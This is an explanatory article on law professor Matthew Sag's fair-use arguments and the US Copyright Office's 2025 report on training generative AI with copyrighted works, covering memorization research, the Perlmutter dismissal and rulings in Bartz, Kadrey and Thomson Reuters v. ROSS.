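# Matthew Sag and the US Copyright Office's 2025 report on generative AI training

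## The report, its release and Sag's place in the debate

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, learn from very large collections of text, pictures and music, much of which is under copyright. Whether developers in the United States may copy this material without permission depends mainly on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), known as the Part 3 report, addresses when that defence should succeed. The Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law, released the report on 9 May 2025. President Donald Trump dismissed the head of the Office the next day.

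Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University in Atlanta, had been writing about copying by machines for sixteen years when the report came out. He holds that training AI on copyrighted works is usually fair use. He disagrees with the Office mainly about what counts as harm to the market for a work and whether licences could supply the data developers need.

### Fair use

Judges created the fair use doctrine, and Congress wrote it into Section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. A court that applies it weighs four factors:

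- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copied work;
- how much of the work the copier took, in relation to the whole;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The list of fair use factors is open-ended, courts have no formula for combining them, and the defendant has the burden of proof. The first factor favors a defendant more if the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or has a different character from the original. The Supreme Court has twice called the fourth factor "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use", but it has also held that the factor's weight varies with the amount of harm and the strength of the other three.

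### What the Office did and what it concluded

The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, and its head is called the Register of Copyrights. Shira Perlmutter has held the post since October 2020. Michigan Public (2025) reported that people who knew the agency described it with words like "stable" and "sleepy."

The US Copyright Office began its work on AI in early 2023 with guidance on registering works that contain AI-generated material, followed by online listening sessions. On 30 August 2023 it published a notice of inquiry on how developers collect and use copyrighted works, how fair use applies, and what licences existed or might exist. It received more than 10,000 comments from all 50 states and 67 countries, according to its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The Office published its response in parts. Part 1, in July 2024, covered digital replicas,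 which are realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Part 2, in January 2025, covered whether works made with AI can be copyrighted.

The commenters disagreed sharply about training. The Copyright Alliance, which sides with copyright owners, warned that unlicensed training would destroy licensing markets and flood the market with poor substitutes for human work. The venture capital firm a16z wrote that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models and would probably cause the United States to lose its lead.

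The U.S. Copyright Office identified several points at which generative AI can involve copying. Developers copy works when they assemble a dataset and again during training. A finished system may copy documents that it retrieves to answer a user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some models also produce near-exact replicas of film stills or news text. In the Office's view, several of these steps infringe copyright unless the developer has a licence or a defence. Each use must then be considered separately, but in light of what the developer ultimately does with the model, since compiling a dataset is rarely the final purpose.

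The Office took a middle position on the second and third factors. According to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026), copying highly creative or unpublished works counts against a developer, copying factual or functional works may count in its favour, and training sets often contain both. Developers ordinarily copy whole works, which also counts against them. But the Office accepted that this can be reasonable where the purpose is transformative and training requires a great many works for the model to learn general patterns, especially if little of the copied material reaches the public. Guardrails, such as filters that block infringing outputs, are therefore part of the legal analysis. How well they work is disputed. Meta has told one court that nobody can get its Llama model to produce more than 1% of any work, while music publishers have told another that Anthropic's guardrails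 are inconsistent and easy to evade.

The Office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It thought that various uses of copyrighted works in training are "likely to be transformative". When a developer deploys a model for research or analysis, the outputs are unlikely to replace the works used to train it. But making commercial use of "vast troves" of works to produce expressive content that competes with them, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", the Office wrote. In cases between these two, the answer depends on which works the developer used, where it got them, for what purpose, and with what controls on the outputs. The Office declined to prejudge any particular case. It was willing to count market dilution as a harm, on the theory that AI outputs can hurt authors by flooding a market even when they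 infringe no single work. It also recommended that the government let the licensing market develop without intervention for now.

The report does not bind courts, as Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025) noted in *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use*. They expected both sides to find support in it, though they also thought the Office had made clear its view that certain uses cannot be fair. Others read it as one-sided. Blake Reid, a law professor at the University of Colorado, called it a "straight-ticket loss for the AI companies" in a post that Common Dreams quoted. The text fits Levi and Ghaemmaghami's reading better. Developers of research tools could cite the report's conclusion in their defence, as could companies whose outputs rarely resemble or compete with the works in their training data. Companies that sell text, images or music made by models trained on unlicensed material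 of these kinds have the most to fear, and they include some of the largest defendants.

### The dismissals and the lawsuit

On Thursday 8 May 2025 Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress and Perlmutter's superior. On Friday 9 May the Office posted the Part 3 report on its website as a "pre-publication version". In a note at the front, the Office explained that it was responding to inquiries from Congress and interest from stakeholders, and promised a final version "in the near future" with no substantive changes expected. It had not released either of the earlier parts in this form, as Mayer Brown pointed out in *United States Copyright Office Weighs in on Fair Use Defense* (2025). On the afternoon of Saturday 10 May the White House told Perlmutter by email that it was removing her. The law firm Epstein Becker Green included the message in its chronology of the week.

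Perlmutter sued on 22 May, arguing that her removal was unconstitutional and violated the separation of powers. An editor's note to Moss (2025), *Copyright and AI, Part III*, a reprint of commentary written two days after the release, lists Todd Blanche, Paul Perkins, Sergio Gor and Trent Morse among the defendants. Perlmutter's argument depends on who appoints the Register. Mondaq explained that the Librarian of Congress, whom the Senate confirms, makes the appointment, not the president. The Library mixes legislative, executive and judicial functions, which led Reid to call it a "hydra".

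In September 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, put Perlmutter back in office. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, but the Court refused on 30 June 2026 in *Blanche v. Perlmutter*. The refusal lets her stay in the post without deciding who has the power to remove a Register, the question in the lawsuit.

The administration dismissed Perlmutter after the report's release and gave no official explanation in the first days. It did so "without directly commenting on the report", according to Axios' *AI copyright report sparks new fight* (2025), and the White House did not immediately answer a request for comment from Fortune (2025). The claim that the report led to her dismissal is an inference. CyberScoop (2025) reported that Democrats and technology experts drew it within days, and some later accounts present it as fact. Legis1, a news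 service that covers Congress, wrote in 2026 that the finding on fair use "drew the ire of the White House".

Besides the one-day gap, the administration's aims give some support to the inference that the report led to Perlmutter's dismissal. The administration wanted to speed up AI development, and an official document that strengthened the case for paid licences worked against that. But Trump had already begun to replace the Library's leadership, dismissing Hayden before the Office released the report. Before he knew of Perlmutter's removal, Reid wondered whether a "purge" was coming and whether the Office had put the report out early because it expected one. If so, the threat of dismissal prompted the release, and the report need not have been the reason for her removal. The unusual pre-publication form fits that account, but it fits the Office's own explanation equally well. The dates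 alone cannot show which account is right, and more than one may be true, since the Office may have hurried because of Hayden's dismissal and the White House may then have disliked what it read.

### Where the report stands now

The promised final version had still not come out in the summer of 2026, more than a year later. After the Supreme Court's refusal, Lowenstein Sandler treated formal publication as a possible result of Perlmutter's continued tenure. Its lawyers thought a final version could carry persuasive weight with courts and Congress while the law remains unsettled. Publication may make little practical difference, because litigants can already cite the pre-publication text and the Office said it expected no substantive changes. However, publication would remove the argument that the Office never finished the document.

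Perlmutter has since defended her Office's work on AI before Congress. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Congressional Hearings and Statements to Congress* lists her testimony of 12 May 2026 to the Senate subcommittee on intellectual property, her first at a hearing since November 2024. She described the 2023 inquiry and the parts of the report, according to IPWatchdog's *Senators Defend Copyright Office Independence* (2026). In Legis1's account of the hearing, Part 3 found that training "likely qualifies as fair use in some circumstances, but not in others". This wording is milder than the report's own sentence about vast troves and competing content, but consistent with it. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, pressed at the hearing for a law that would tell creators when developers train on their works.

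Perlmutter also told the senators that her Office belongs in the Library of Congress, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026). Within a month, in the second week of June 2026, the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote. The bill would end the Library's supervision of the Office, give several powers directly to the Register, and make the Register a presidential appointee whom the Senate confirms. Mullin (2026) reported the vote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, which also ran on Techdirt's *copyright office* page. He urged the Senate to reject the bill, arguing that it would make the Office more political.

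The bill does not appear to have become law. The Internet Archive and the Authors Alliance still referred to "proposals" to restructure the Library and its relationship with the Office in a Future Knowledge podcast note of 18 November 2026, *The Future of the Library of Congress*. The bill lapses if the Senate does not act before the present Congress ends in January 2027. Congress has passed no law on AI training, and fair use remains unsettled in the courts, as Giella (2026) reported in late November in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*.

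### Sag's work on machine copying

Sag came to the subject through search engines and digital libraries. His article "Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology" appeared in the *Northwestern University Law Review* in 2009, while Google was scanning millions of books. Over the next five years he joined briefs on behalf of digital humanities and law scholars in the lawsuits over that scanning, *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* and *Authors Guild v. Google*. The defendants won both cases on appeal, and the Office relied on both in the Part 3 report. The idea at the centre of Sag's position, non-expressive use, came out of this work. He uses the term for copying by machines that does not communicate a work's original expression to a new audience.

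When generative AI arrived, Sag extended the argument and marked its limits. "Copyright Safety for Generative AI" (2023) introduced what he calls the "Snoopy problem". A model trained on thousands of pictures of a famous cartoon character may reproduce the character even if it hasn't memorized any single picture, because copyright protects characters at a fairly abstract level. In *Copyright and AI Training*, Sag describes a second article, "Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI" (2024), as separating genuinely non-expressive training from training that competes with the works it draws on. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria used a term from that article but rejected its conclusion on the fourth fair use factor.

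Sag also contributed to the record the Office used. He spoke at one of its listening sessions in April 2023 and at its webinar on international copyright that July. On 12 July 2023 he testified on AI and copyright before the same Senate subcommittee that would question Perlmutter three years later. On 30 October 2023 he and two other law professors, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman, answered the Office's notice of inquiry, and they filed reply comments on 6 December. In the Part 3 report the Office quoted the three of them among the many commenters who saw training as highly transformative, and cited Sag's 2023 article for the Snoopy problem.

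His response to the report has no single home. Sag, in *Curriculum Vitae*, last updated in August 2026, lists no statement from May 2025 on either the report or Perlmutter's dismissal, and the blog of Sag has no post between early April and 11 September of that year. What he has published since then takes up the questions that the Office addressed, under titles that never name the report:

| Date | Work | Subject |
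|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | "Piracy, Proxies, and Performance", blog post | A study of what pirated books add to the performance of language models |
| 29 September 2025 | Brief of copyright law professors in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | Support for an AI company's appeal on fair use |
| 15 October 2025 | "Competition from AI music, Country Girls Make Do", blog post | Songs from the AI services Suno and Udio |
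| 6 November 2025 | "Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)", blog post | A ruling that let authors' claims against OpenAI go ahead |
| 19 November 2025 | "The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale", *ProMarket* | Whether licences can supply training data |
| 21 November 2025 | "A handful of cherries does not make a sundae", blog post | Companion to the *ProMarket* article |
| 11 December 2025 | "The Mouse and the Model", blog post | The partnership between Disney and OpenAI |
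| 24 December 2025 | "Fair Use and Generative AI", one of a set of student guides | Teaching paper |
| Forthcoming, 2026 | "Copyright's Jagged Frontier", *Duke Law Journal* | AI and copyright as the litigation matures |

Sag made some of his most direct statements on these questions before the report came out, including the 2023 comments and a submission of 14 March 2025 to the White House on copyright and its planned AI strategy. They show his views on the issues at the time, but they cannot count as his verdict on the Office's answers.

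## Whether training is a transformative use

### Non-expressive use

Copyright protects an author's expression, such as the wording of a novel or the lines of a drawing, but not facts, ideas or general styles. Sag's argument about training begins with his view that the owner of that expression is entitled to control its communication to the public. Printing and selling a novel without permission interferes with that control, but running it through a computer to count its words does not if nobody is shown the text, even though the computer copies every page. Sag calls such copying non-expressive use and holds that it is normally fair.

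Courts allowed this kind of copying long before generative AI. *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* (Sag and Yu, 2025) traces the idea to reverse engineering and search engines. In 1992 and 2000, a federal appeals court let software companies copy whole programs to learn how to make compatible products. In 2009, in *A.V. v. iParadigms*, another appeals court let a plagiarism-detection service store students' essays to compare new essays with them. The HathiTrust and Google Books decisions then extended this to book search. In each case, the defendant copied entire works but gave the public something else, such as a compatible game or the places in a book where a word appears.

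Sag treats training the same way. A developer copies a vast collection of works to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. In his view, the weights retain mostly patterns that run across many works. In their 2023 comments, which the U.S. Copyright Office quoted, Sag, Samuelson and Sprigman wrote that training does not usurp an owner's interest in communicating her expression to the public, "because that expression is not communicated."

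In *Answers to Questions*, his written replies to senators after the July 2023 hearing, Sag said that this fair use rationale no longer applies if ordinary and foreseeable uses of a system produce outputs that infringe the works it was trained on. He saw no other obvious fair use argument, except perhaps for noncommercial research.

### The Office's answer

Copyright owners told the Office that no doctrine of non-expressive use exists. The Motion Picture Association pointed out that the legal test asks whether a use is transformative, not whether it is "expressive". The Office did not go that far, but it called the claim that training is inherently non-expressive "mistaken". Language models train on passages that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The Office wrote that models absorb from these passages how writers select and arrange words across sentences,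 paragraphs and whole documents, which is "the essence of linguistic expression". It also noted that developers could use footage from street-view and security cameras to teach a model what the world looks like, but often choose stock photography. The Office inferred that they want outputs with the expressive qualities of the originals.

This shows that training uses expression, but not that it delivers any author's protected expression to anyone, which is Sag's test. The habits of arrangement that a model learns from millions of books belong to no single author, and the Office accepts that copyright does not protect style as a separate element. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, a proposed brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that "vague assertions" that models "absorb" expressive value do not make training less transformative. He may have had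 the plaintiffs in mind, but the objection also applies to the Office's wording.

The Office makes a stronger argument about purpose. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a magazine licence for Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph. The portrait looked quite different from the photograph, but the Supreme Court found that the licence served substantially the same purpose as the photograph and held that the first fair use factor weighed against the Foundation. Likewise, a developer who sells a story generator can share a novelist's purpose of entertaining readers even if the generator never repeats the novelist's sentences. Sag's definition of non-expressive use gives that similarity of purpose little weight.

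Rejecting the label did not lead the Office to reject the defence. It thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". It found it hard to compare copies of *The Big Sleep* in various languages with a model that can translate emails and correct grammar "without perceiving a transformation". But it treated transformativeness as a matter of degree, which depends on what the model can do and how the developer deploys it:

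- Training is most transformative when the model serves research or works in a closed system on a task that replaces nobody's work, such as content moderation.
- Training an audio model on recordings to generate new recordings is "at best, modestly transformative", because the new ones aim to satisfy the same listeners. Using the same model to remove distortion is more transformative.
- Further training an image model on a popular animated series, so that it can draw the characters, is hard to see as transformative at all.

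The Office treated RAG separately, because a system that retrieves a news article to answer a question uses that article for its content. If the answer summarises the article instead of linking to it, the use is less likely to be transformative.

The Office also rejected the argument that a model learns from books just as a person does, which some commenters had taken from the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey. It replied that a student cannot rely on fair use to copy every book in a library for her own education. It added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale". Sag's argument does not rely on the comparison, since it depends on what reaches an audience rather than how the learning happens.

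### Whole works and guardrails

The two sides are closer on the third factor, the amount copied. Sag and his co-authors told the Office that copying complete works is reasonable as an "intermediate technical step" when the process does not pass the original expression on to a new audience. The Office thought copying whole works was less clearly justified for AI than for Google Books. A search engine must copy a book to find phrases in it, but a large model does not need any particular book. Meta itself told a court that no individual text contributes materially to its model's performance. Publishers used this point against developers, arguing that fair use should not give a "volume discount" to those who copy the most.

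The Office was open to the copying of whole works when the public sees little of them. Google Books showed at most three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page, and permanently blocked parts of every book. Generative AI has to rely on guardrails to limit what the public sees. The Office wrote that when guardrails prevent infringing outputs, the third fair use factor weighs less heavily against the developer, and training may also count as more transformative under the first factor.

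Sag reaches much the same conclusion through the idea of non-expressive use. That defense fails if the system regularly outputs protected expression, so a developer who relies on it must prevent such outputs. In 2023 he suggested to senators an optional safe harbor for developers who follow good practice, including removing duplicate works from training data. In his 2026 brief, he argues that courts should measure transformativeness "by outputs under realistic conditions".

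In its footnotes, the Office approvingly quoted the joint comments' statement that training usually begins with scraping that creates stored copies of "millions or billions" of works. But it cited their discussion of non-expressive use as an example of the position it went on to reject.

### Memorization and the Snoopy problem

How often models reproduce their training data therefore matters to both arguments. Training pushes a model towards outputs that resemble its examples, and does not guarantee that it will learn only general patterns. The Office illustrated this with Meta's Llama 3, which had memorized the linguist Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, the model assigned "green" a probability of 20%, and it assigned each later word a probability above 90%.

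In 2023 Sag told senators that infringing outputs were "extremely rare" and that training data becomes part of a model only in rare cases, usually because the developer failed to remove duplicates. He made an exception for characters because of the Snoopy problem. A text normally infringes the copyright in a novel only if it follows the wording or detailed plot quite closely, but a drawing need only be recognizable as Snoopy to infringe, in any pose or setting. Removing exact duplicates does not help much, because a model can learn the character from different pictures.

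*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), by A. Feder Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, complicated this picture. The researchers studied models whose weights anyone can download. They divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for passages covering 42% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. This threshold is strict, since reaching it requires a probability of about 98.6% on average for each correct token. In a later version of the paper, the researchers reported generating the entire Harry Potter book almost word for word from a prompt containing only the start of its first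 chapter.

Sag (2026), in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, accepts the finding. He still thinks training has a strong claim to fair use, but he concedes that, given the finding, the claim will falter in particular contexts. Most models memorize little from most books, while some memorize a few books almost completely. The degree of similarity needed for infringement also varies by medium. A few notes of a song or a rough sketch of a character can be enough, while prose requires much closer copying. These two kinds of variation compound each other, so a developer could train a music model and a text model in nearly the same way and face very different legal risks. Too many infringing outputs would undermine the claim that training is transformative. Sag therefore considers filters on prompts and outputs a practical necessity, although he expects them to block some lawful expression.

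The Harry Potter result is a problem for any defence that relies on Google Books. The court in that case warned that a search tool able to reveal a coherent block of 16% of a book "would raise a very different question". But few people prompt a chatbot with half-passages from a novel they already have, and a test of that kind would presumably count for less under Sag's "realistic conditions". That reply is weaker for models like Llama, because anyone can run the published weights without the company's filters.

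Memorization may also make the model an infringing copy. The Office saw a "strong argument" that copying a model's weights reproduces any work memorized in them, even if someone other than the developer does the copying. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, object that the Office cited no case for this argument. They expect courts to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. American courts have not yet faced the question. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not a copy of Getty's pictures.

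### One model, three uses

Suppose a company trains one language model on a large collection of text that includes a famous series of novels about a boy detective. It then offers the model for three purposes.

A university might use a model to trace how fiction has described illness over two centuries, and receive tables and dates. The Office would place this at the most transformative end of its scale, and Sag would call it non-expressive use. Neither would object to the model having processed whole novels.

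The company also sells a general chatbot, which drafts letters, explains tax forms and sometimes writes an original mystery story. The Office would probably find the training transformative overall, but less so to the extent that the product is aimed at mystery readers. In Sag's view, the original stories don't affect the first factor, because they contain no protected expression from the novels. Sag and the Office really disagree here, and guardrails don't resolve the disagreement, because the stories contain nothing infringing to filter out.

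Finally, the company trains the model further on the series and sells new adventures of the boy detective. The Office would find it hard to call this transformative unless the stories commented on or parodied the originals. Sag's defence also fails, because the foreseeable outputs reproduce a protected character. A filter that blocks long verbatim passages would not prevent this, since the stories could reproduce the character in entirely new sentences.

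A general chatbot that occasionally writes such an adventure at a user's request is a harder case. The Office would consider how the chatbot is deployed and how well its guardrails work, while Sag would consider what happens in ordinary use. Neither has said how many infringing stories would be too many.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and pirated books

In June 2025, about six weeks after the Office released its report, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco issued the first of two early rulings on language models. Three authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. Alsup held that the training was fair use and highly transformative. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, so he did not have to decide whether such copies would change the result. Sag notes in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* that Alsup and the judge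 in the other early ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta*, both treated safeguards against infringing outputs as material. Alsup also compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer, an analogy the Office had just rejected.

The authors won on piracy. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them in a permanent library, whether or not it used them for training. Alsup treated the library as a separate use and ruled that it was not fair, although he allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Statutory damages normally start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement, so a trial could have cost the company far more. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed either half of the ruling.

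The Office and Sag both reject a flat rule on piracy, but they differ on where it belongs in the fair use analysis. The Office concluded that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against fair use "without being determinative". It counted this under the first factor because unlawful access affects the character of the use. It acknowledged that the Supreme Court has doubted whether bad faith matters to fair use, but thought that training on pirated works went further than the earlier cases. It also identified possible lost sales under the fourth factor.

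Sag treats piracy only as a fourth-factor question. In 2023 he and his co-authors warned the Office that it would be "unwise to elevate lawful access to a per se rule", partly because a ban would hinder academic research without generally helping copyright owners. But they also acknowledged the argument that owners have a right to charge for access to their works, and that commercial developers may act unfairly if they bypass that market without a compelling reason. The Office cited this passage to support its own view. In his 2026 brief Sag describes OpenAI's "unsavory sources" as a fourth-factor consideration and "not a distinct use", which conflicts with Alsup's approach.

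Whether a court weighs piracy under the first or the fourth factor could decide a case. Under the fourth factor, the court would ask what the owner lost. A developer who pirated a widely sold novel deprived someone of at least one sale, while one who pirated a book that nobody sells may have caused little loss. The Office's first-factor approach would count the piracy against both developers. Alsup's approach would go further, because a developer could win on training and still owe damages for the library of pirated copies.

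### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

The most serious setback for non-expressive use came from a case about a legal search engine rather than a chatbot. ROSS Intelligence's search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions, which are free of copyright. To train it, ROSS had a contractor write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with good and bad answers. The contractor's writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, add to opinions. ROSS's users never saw the headnotes.

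In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters, finding that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair, though he counted the third fair use factor in ROSS's favour because ROSS had not made the headnotes available to the public. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, described the technology as "decidedly niche" and noted that attention was already shifting to what the ruling meant for generative AI. He took part in the copyright professors' brief supporting ROSS's appeal.

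The appeal failed on 29 September 2026, exactly a year after the professors filed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the Third Circuit that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. It had advertised its product against Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

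This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Sag's theory, because ROSS lost even though it copied text to train a machine and showed none of it to its users. The Office's emphasis on purpose and competition predicts the result much better. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court for doing "a disservice to fair use" and for misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

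It is less clear how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026) sees it as a bad sign for generative AI defendants in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance. But the court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative. Copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The facts were unusually bad for ROSS, which took material from one company to build a competing product. A general chatbot competes less directly with any one novelist than ROSS did with Westlaw, though a specialised tool trained on a competitor's reference work would compete just as directly. The ruling also does not bind the courts in California and New York that are hearing the largest generative AI cases.

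The next important decision may come in one of those cases, from Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that, as of late October 2026, Stein was considering whether training on books and news articles is fair use. His ruling would be the first on that question in the Second Circuit, where Google Books was decided, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. The Justice Department told Stein on 1 September that training is highly transformative and that courts should consider it separately from any infringing outputs. Sag mostly agreed in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. But separating the two completely would go further than his own brief, in which he uses outputs to judge the training. If Stein separates them completely, evidence of memorization could make OpenAI liable for particular outputs but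 leave its defence of training intact. Under Sag's test or the Office's, enough of that evidence could defeat the defence.

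## Whether competition from non-infringing outputs counts as harm

Even if Judge Stein finds OpenAI's training transformative, he will have to weigh the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the copied works. Sag and the Office agree that a developer harms that market when its chatbot gives users the text of a novel they would otherwise have bought. They disagree about whether it also counts as harm when an author loses sales to new works that copy nothing protected from hers.

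### The Office's case for market dilution

Under Section 107, courts must consider "the effect of the use upon the potential market" for a work, or upon its value. The U.S. Copyright Office read this to cover any effect, including sales lost to non-infringing works. It also cited *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a 1994 Supreme Court case about a rap parody, which requires courts to ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. Training one model on one romance novel may cause its author no measurable loss, but the loss could be large if every developer is allowed to copy every romance novel and sell a model that writes more of them.

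The Office was most concerned about the speed and volume of AI output. A model can generate a novel in minutes, while a human rival who has read a novelist's books would still take months to write one. The Office predicted that thousands of AI-generated romances would reduce sales of the human-written ones in the training data and make them harder for readers to find. Music streaming services usually divide a pool of royalties according to how often people play each track, so AI songs can also reduce a musician's income even if her audience stays the same.

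The Office also counted imitation of style as harm, even though copyright does not protect style. The Writers Guild of America had told it that writers would have to compete with scripts from models trained on their own work. In another example, users of OpenAI's image generator made many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, in March 2025. The Office thought that such pictures could undermine the studio's licensing opportunities even if none of them copied a particular film.

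The underlying argument for counting this competition as harm is about the purpose of copyright, which gives authors exclusive rights so that they have a reason to write. If developers can use novels to build a model that makes writing novels unprofitable, then fair use, a defence intended to encourage creativity, ends up discouraging it.

The Office admitted that it was in "uncharted territory". Authors Alliance had told it that no fair use case had ever taken such a broad view of market harm. Meta had cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 reverse-engineering case in which copying had let a company sell games of the same type, and an appeals court declined to count that as harm. The wording of the statute doesn't settle the matter either. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that a parody may destroy demand for the original, as a scathing review might, without causing any harm that copyright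 law recognises. Courts therefore already ignore some real losses, and they need a reason either to count dilution as harm or to exclude it.

### Sag's case for expressive substitution

Sag counts competition as harm only when it involves expressive substitution, which occurs when people receive an author's protected expression from someone else in place of her work. He sees copyright as control over the communication of one's own expression, so only a loss in the value of that control qualifies. A romance novelist, for example, never had a right to be free of competition from other romance novelists. In "Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI" (2024), he considered the sales that authors might lose indirectly to new works that copy nothing, and concluded that these losses should not defeat fair use.

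He applied the same idea to ROSS, the legal search company, with less certainty. When the trial court ruled against ROSS in February 2025, he wrote that the court's finding on the fourth factor "may not be entirely unreasonable", because ROSS had set out to build an alternative to Westlaw. Seven months later he and four other professors filed a brief with the appeals court. According to his summary in *Publications*, they argued that competition from a product is not market harm if the product does not substitute for the copied work. These positions are consistent only if ROSS's search engine did not substitute for Westlaw's headnotes, and his February comment suggests that he once thought this was arguable.

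Another argument for Sag's side is that authors lose sales to dilution whether or not anyone copied them. A romance novelist whose books no developer ever used loses just as many sales to AI romances, yet she has no claim. The Office could reply that models would be much worse at writing romances if developers had to leave out every unlicensed one. That is plausible, but a plaintiff would have to prove that models work this way.

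### A romance novelist's lost sales

Suppose a novelist publishes a romance about a lighthouse keeper who falls in love with the surveyor sent to close her lighthouse. A developer trains a model on the novel and millions of other books, and people use the model to write fiction for sale.

| Output | Harm in Sag's view? | Harm in the Office's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Her novel, almost word for word | Yes | Yes |
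| A retelling in new words that closely follows her plot and characters | Yes, if it is close enough to infringe | Yes |
| A different story in her style | No | Yes |
| A thousand unrelated romances | No | Yes, as market dilution |

Sag's approach requires a court to compare texts. Anyone may use the idea of a lighthouse keeper in love with a surveyor, but copyright protects a detailed sequence of scenes and a fully developed heroine. Courts have long made this comparison, though it can be difficult.

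The Office's approach requires an estimate of sales. Suppose readers buy a million romances a year, spread evenly over 5,000 human-written titles, or 200 copies each. If the thousand AI romances sell equally well and readers buy no more books than before, each human-written title falls to about 167 copies. If each AI title sells a tenth as many copies as a human-written one, each human-written title still sells about 196. The number of AI books on the market is therefore a poor measure of the harm unless people buy them.

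### *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other and disagreed on whether competition from non-infringing outputs counts as harm. *Training on Trial* (2026) notes that they differed over how to treat both market harm and pirated books.

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. He wrote that copyright law exists to advance original works and "not to protect authors against competition". He found that the fourth factor favoured Anthropic on training.

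Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over the training of its Llama models. Judge Chhabria, who heard the case, adopted the "indirect substitution" framing from Sag's 2024 article, as Sag points out, but rejected the article's conclusion that such losses don't count. "But that can't be right," Chhabria wrote. In his view, a reader who buys an AI-generated romance novel instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the new book copies nothing. He also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in very little time.

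Chhabria thought AI biographies of Lyndon Johnson might do little damage to Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, which many readers specifically want, but he expected them to hurt lesser-known biographies. That could discourage people from writing biographies. He thought authors would often win cases like this one on dilution grounds.

The dilution argument did not succeed in Kadrey v. Meta. The plaintiffs had concentrated on Llama's ability to repeat passages from their books and on lost licensing fees, and Chhabria rejected both arguments. They offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, while Meta had an expert analysis that found that Llama's release had not affected the plaintiffs' book sales. Because Chhabria considered the training highly transformative, the plaintiffs needed a clear win on the fourth factor. He therefore ruled for Meta, but stressed that he was not declaring its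 training lawful in general.

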